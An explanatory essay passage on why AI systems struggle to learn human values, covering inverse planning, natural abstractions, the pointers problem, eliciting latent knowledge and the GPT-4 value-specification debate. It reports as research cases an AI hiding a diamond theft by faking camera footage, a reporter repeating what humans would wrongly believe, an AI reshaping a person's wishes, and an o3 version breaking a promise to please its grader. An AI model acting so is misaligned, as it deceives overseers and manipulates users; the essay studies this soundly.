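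Scientists often settle such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy is a million bits long. Adding a short instruction to any pair's program turns it into a program for the policy, so no pair's program can be much shorter than a million bits. The three strange pairs come close to this minimum, because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines. A sensible pair probably needs more, since it must also specify how much each bias affects him in each situation. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

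Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible pairs of values and planner are longer, but they proved that every sensible pair has a mirror image of about the same length. In the mirror image, every value changes sign and the planner treats every value as its opposite, so the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the man wants what he seems to want or the reverse. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the right pair is a single symbol, but they would need to know the right pair first.

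Inverse planning avoids this problem by assuming a planner. The earlier calculation about the student and the food trucks used a probability of 0.9 that he does what suits him, which made one combination of ranking and belief 40 percent likely. If that probability is 0.1, the same walk makes the combination only 0.2 percent likely. The walk doesn't support the usual assumption either, since its probability, averaged over the 18 combinations, is 11 percent if he usually chooses well and 25 percent if he usually chooses badly.

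In what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the easy goal inference problem, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any series of observations. Christiano thinks this problem is still wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person lets a machine act as well as the person would, but no better. To do better, the machine needs an account of the person's mistakes, so that it can separate the behaviour it should copy from the behaviour it should discard.

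Researchers usually assume that people make simple mistakes, such as choosing at random but favouring the better options. This assumption works for driving, because drivers mostly do what they mean to do. Christiano doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. A machine also can't learn the right account of people's mistakes by improving its predictions, because the rival accounts of the cake make the same predictions.

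### Shared assumptions and self-reports

Still, people judge one another's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Most would find it absurd to suppose that the man wants to fail at everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could have deduced them from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people make worse choices when a temptation is in front of them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from enough data, and their result doesn't show that learning values is hopeless.

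The man's own statement that he made a mistake doesn't settle what he values by itself. A predictor that predicts he will eat the cake also predicts his regret, so his words are part of the behaviour that needs interpreting. Treating them as evidence of his values requires assuming that people are usually right about their own mistakes. This assumption is modest, but it rules out many interpretations. For example, if he is right that the cake was a mistake and right to be content with most of his life, then he neither always does what he values most nor always does the opposite.

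Predicting a person settles less about their values when their judgments of themselves change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions changes what people say about their own values. They also describe a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that relies on what a person says would have to choose when to ask and whether to argue with them first. If it can also influence the person, it may improve its score, by its own estimate, by turning them into someone whose wishes are easier to satisfy.

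The workings of a mind can provide evidence of what a person values that behaviour doesn't. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, but Bob's confident play suggests that he may have an even stronger one. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants the money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that he will win. Both motives lead to the same call, even though they assign exactly opposite values to the outcomes.

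One version of the player would estimate her chances from the cards and call when they were above half, while the other would estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call when they were below half. Reading the procedure in her head would therefore give good evidence about what she wants, provided that the reader knew what each part of it stood for. Observing her in games where she knows Bob's hand would also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting those games also requires many normative assumptions.

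### Looking for values inside a predictor

A predictor that models minds richly might contain a variable for values that designers could find and use. John Wentworth, who researches how minds form concepts, considers this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Predictive power alone does not guarantee such a variable. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they did, including what they did because of their values. But it would have no variable for values that anyone could point to, just as a simulation of every molecule in a forest would have none for trees.

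However, neural networks trained to predict often have a simple internal signal for trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has no noticeable effect a mile away, but knowing that it is a tree helps to predict other trees. A system with limited capacity benefits from keeping such summaries and dropping the rest, so different systems should arrive at similar ones. Wentworth thinks that people are natural abstractions too, and that they have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

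Wentworth estimated a 70 percent chance that many kinds of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal representation of human values. Wentworth later explained that the figure was for the things people care about, and that it is less certain whether values themselves are a natural abstraction. Even if a system has such a representation, further training has to make the system act on it. Feedback from people must be accurate enough to lead the system to its representation of values, but too noisy for the system to learn how people produce the feedback and aim for that instead. Wentworth put the chance of this at 10 to 20 percent, and the chance of the whole route working at about 10 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but Wentworth thought a system was more likely to form the representation than to be trained to act on it.

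Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one learner's hidden variable can always be calculated from another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable must meet two conditions. Once its value is known, knowing one observation doesn't help predict the other, and either observation alone is enough to work out its value. If both conditions hold, Alice's variable can be calculated from whatever variables Bob uses to explain the connection between the observations. No weaker conditions guarantee this, because Bob might use one of the observations as his variable.

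The guarantee also holds approximately:

uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's ≤ m + 2r

Here m measures how much of the connection Bob's variables leave unexplained, and r is the larger of the two uncertainties about Alice's variable that remain after seeing each observation alone. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

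Suppose the man's lunches alone are enough to show how strongly cake attracts him, his dinners alone are too, and this attraction explains the whole connection between them. Any other learner that explains the connection must then have variables from which the strength of the attraction can be calculated. But the calculation might be extremely complicated, since even the molecular simulation would meet this condition. The theorem also doesn't show whether the attraction is a value or a weakness. Even a perfect translation between the two accounts of the cake wouldn't show this, because both contain the same attraction.

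### What values refer to

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes a further difficulty, which is that human values depend on hidden variables in people's own models of the world. These variables represent things people care about but must infer from what they see and hear, such as trees and other people's happiness. People also care about the real state of those things, so someone who wants a missing friend to be alive doesn't merely want to believe it.

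Wentworth imagines an AI that learns a person's values by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures hardly show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The person gives a low rank only to worlds where the news shows mass graves. The AI may then learn that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. Having the person rank the AI's actions instead won't help if the person can't foresee their effects.

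The AI can't simply adopt the person's model of the world, because that model may be wrong. But if the AI uses a more accurate one, some of what the person cares about may have no counterpart in it. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. The man with the cake might want to rid his body of "toxins" that correspond to nothing in his blood. A helpful doctor would probably conclude he wants to be healthy, but another person might say he wants the ritual of a cleansing diet.

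Behaviour also gives little evidence of what a person values in the parts of the world they can't influence. Wentworth points out that people can care about the happiness of strangers their choices will never affect. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the task of predicting such values from limited behaviour the value generalization problem, and argues that a theory of mind can help with it. For example, the man may want to be healthy so that he can see his grandchildren grow up. A predictor that represents this connection can infer that he cares about their health too, which a scorer with only a record of his meals could not do.

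### What a person would say and what is so

A designer might try asking the predictor what is happening. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge* using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose videos look best. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a fake image of it. The people would see only a safe diamond, although the AI must represent the tampering somehow, since it predicts the fake image correctly.

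The designers therefore train an extra part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple cases in which people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both answer correctly in the simple cases, but if the diamond has gone and the AI has made the video show it still in place, only the direct translator reports that it is missing.

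If training rewards agreement with human labels, errors in those labels favour the simulator. If people mislabelled 50 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect translator would match 99.5 percent of the labels and a perfect simulator would match all of them. Even without mistakes, the two would get the same score, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

The human simulator has a rich model of a mind, so improving that model only makes the simulator better at repeating what people would mistakenly believe. If a restaurant calls a sugary dessert "light", a meal planner that simulates the man will correctly report that he would consider it healthy. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), notes that even a perfect model of people's judgments would lead a search to what looks good to them but may not be good.

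### The dispute over GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models answer many ethical questions sensibly, and that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify human values. Barnett was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, had written about a person who asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The genie throws her out, because the wish left out most of what the person wanted. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had compared AI to the magic broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron.

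Barnett accepted that these writers never thought an advanced AI would fail to understand people, but claimed they expected it to be hard to obtain an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. An AI that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gives its judgments when asked. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to providing such a function, and that people would soon be able to get an adequate one by asking a later model. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that having such a function would solve the whole problem.

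Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligent AI to predict human judgments well. He thought the difficulty was getting human values into an AI's own preferences, and the complexity of those values meant there was more to get in. Soares added that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does is different from identifying goals that would remain good if a powerful system pursued them as hard as it could. Training can correct a system's wrong beliefs about people because they lead to wrong predictions, but wrong preferences need not do so, and training doesn't automatically correct them.

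*The Value Learning Problem*, a 2016 paper by Soares, contains support for both sides. Barnett quotes its warning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. But the paper also says that a superintelligent machine would do what its designers programmed it to do, which might not be what they intended.

Barnett is right that language models have made some of the work easier. A text predictor is trained on many discussions of temptation and regret, so it can supply many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann could not derive from behaviour. If asked about the man and his cake, it might well suggest helping him avoid temptation. The designers would still be assuming that such answers are correct, but that assumption is much shorter to state than a list of every human bias. The assumption is least secure in unfamiliar cases, where people have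 written little or would disagree.

None of this makes a system act on the information it has. The late version of o3 tested by Højmark and colleagues broke its promise in order to suit its grader, although it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. This was one model in an artificial test.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that AIs with strange motives might still be reliable enough for practical use, as image classifiers can be even though they make mistakes that people wouldn't. But the paper says that relying on such motives to stop an AI that is smarter than people from seeking power over them is extremely dangerous.

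### Copying the person instead

Designers could avoid having to separate a person's values from their mistakes by building a system that does what the person would do. It could reproduce human judgment about cakes, promises and genocides without anyone finding a reward function. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that it is hard to locate what people care about, but treats pure imitation of humans as the one major exception. He says the problems with imitation come largely from human shortcomings, especially those of groups.

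Imitation also copies those shortcomings. If the man eats the cake every evening, a perfect imitation of him orders it every evening. Combining several imitations removes only some of the errors. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97 percent of the time. But all three will order the cake, because they all copy his consistent weakness for it. Goldberg's formulas likewise kept whatever was wrong with the clinicians' usual weights.

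A system that had learned a man's values and an accurate account of his mistakes could make better choices than he does. If the account is wrong, though, the system may override choices he was right to make. When nobody has good reason to trust the account, an imitator that can ask questions and wait for an answer, as a sensible person might, may therefore be safer.

Both approaches also depend on whether human values are worth copying. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record gives reason to think that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also think any solution must address the possibility that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that undermine those values. Even perfectly separating the man's values from his mistakes would not show that his values were good.

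### Which problems a better model of minds would solve

Some of these difficulties are worse for a system that only adds up cues. If the system, like the scorer, has no variable that represents what the man wants, designers can't find one. A model of his mind can estimate what he would choose if he learned how much sugar was in the cake, which helps to separate his false beliefs from his wishes. An imitator needs similar knowledge to stay accurate when a restaurant changes its menu or the way it describes its desserts.

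A man may eat cake because he values it or because he is weak, and both accounts can predict the same thoughts and actions, so a better model of his mind doesn't remove the ambiguity. A better model also doesn't make a system report the truth when people would believe something false, or make it act on the values it represents. Even if the system understood the man as well as his closest friend does, its designers would still need to choose normative assumptions, train it to report honestly and shape its own motives.
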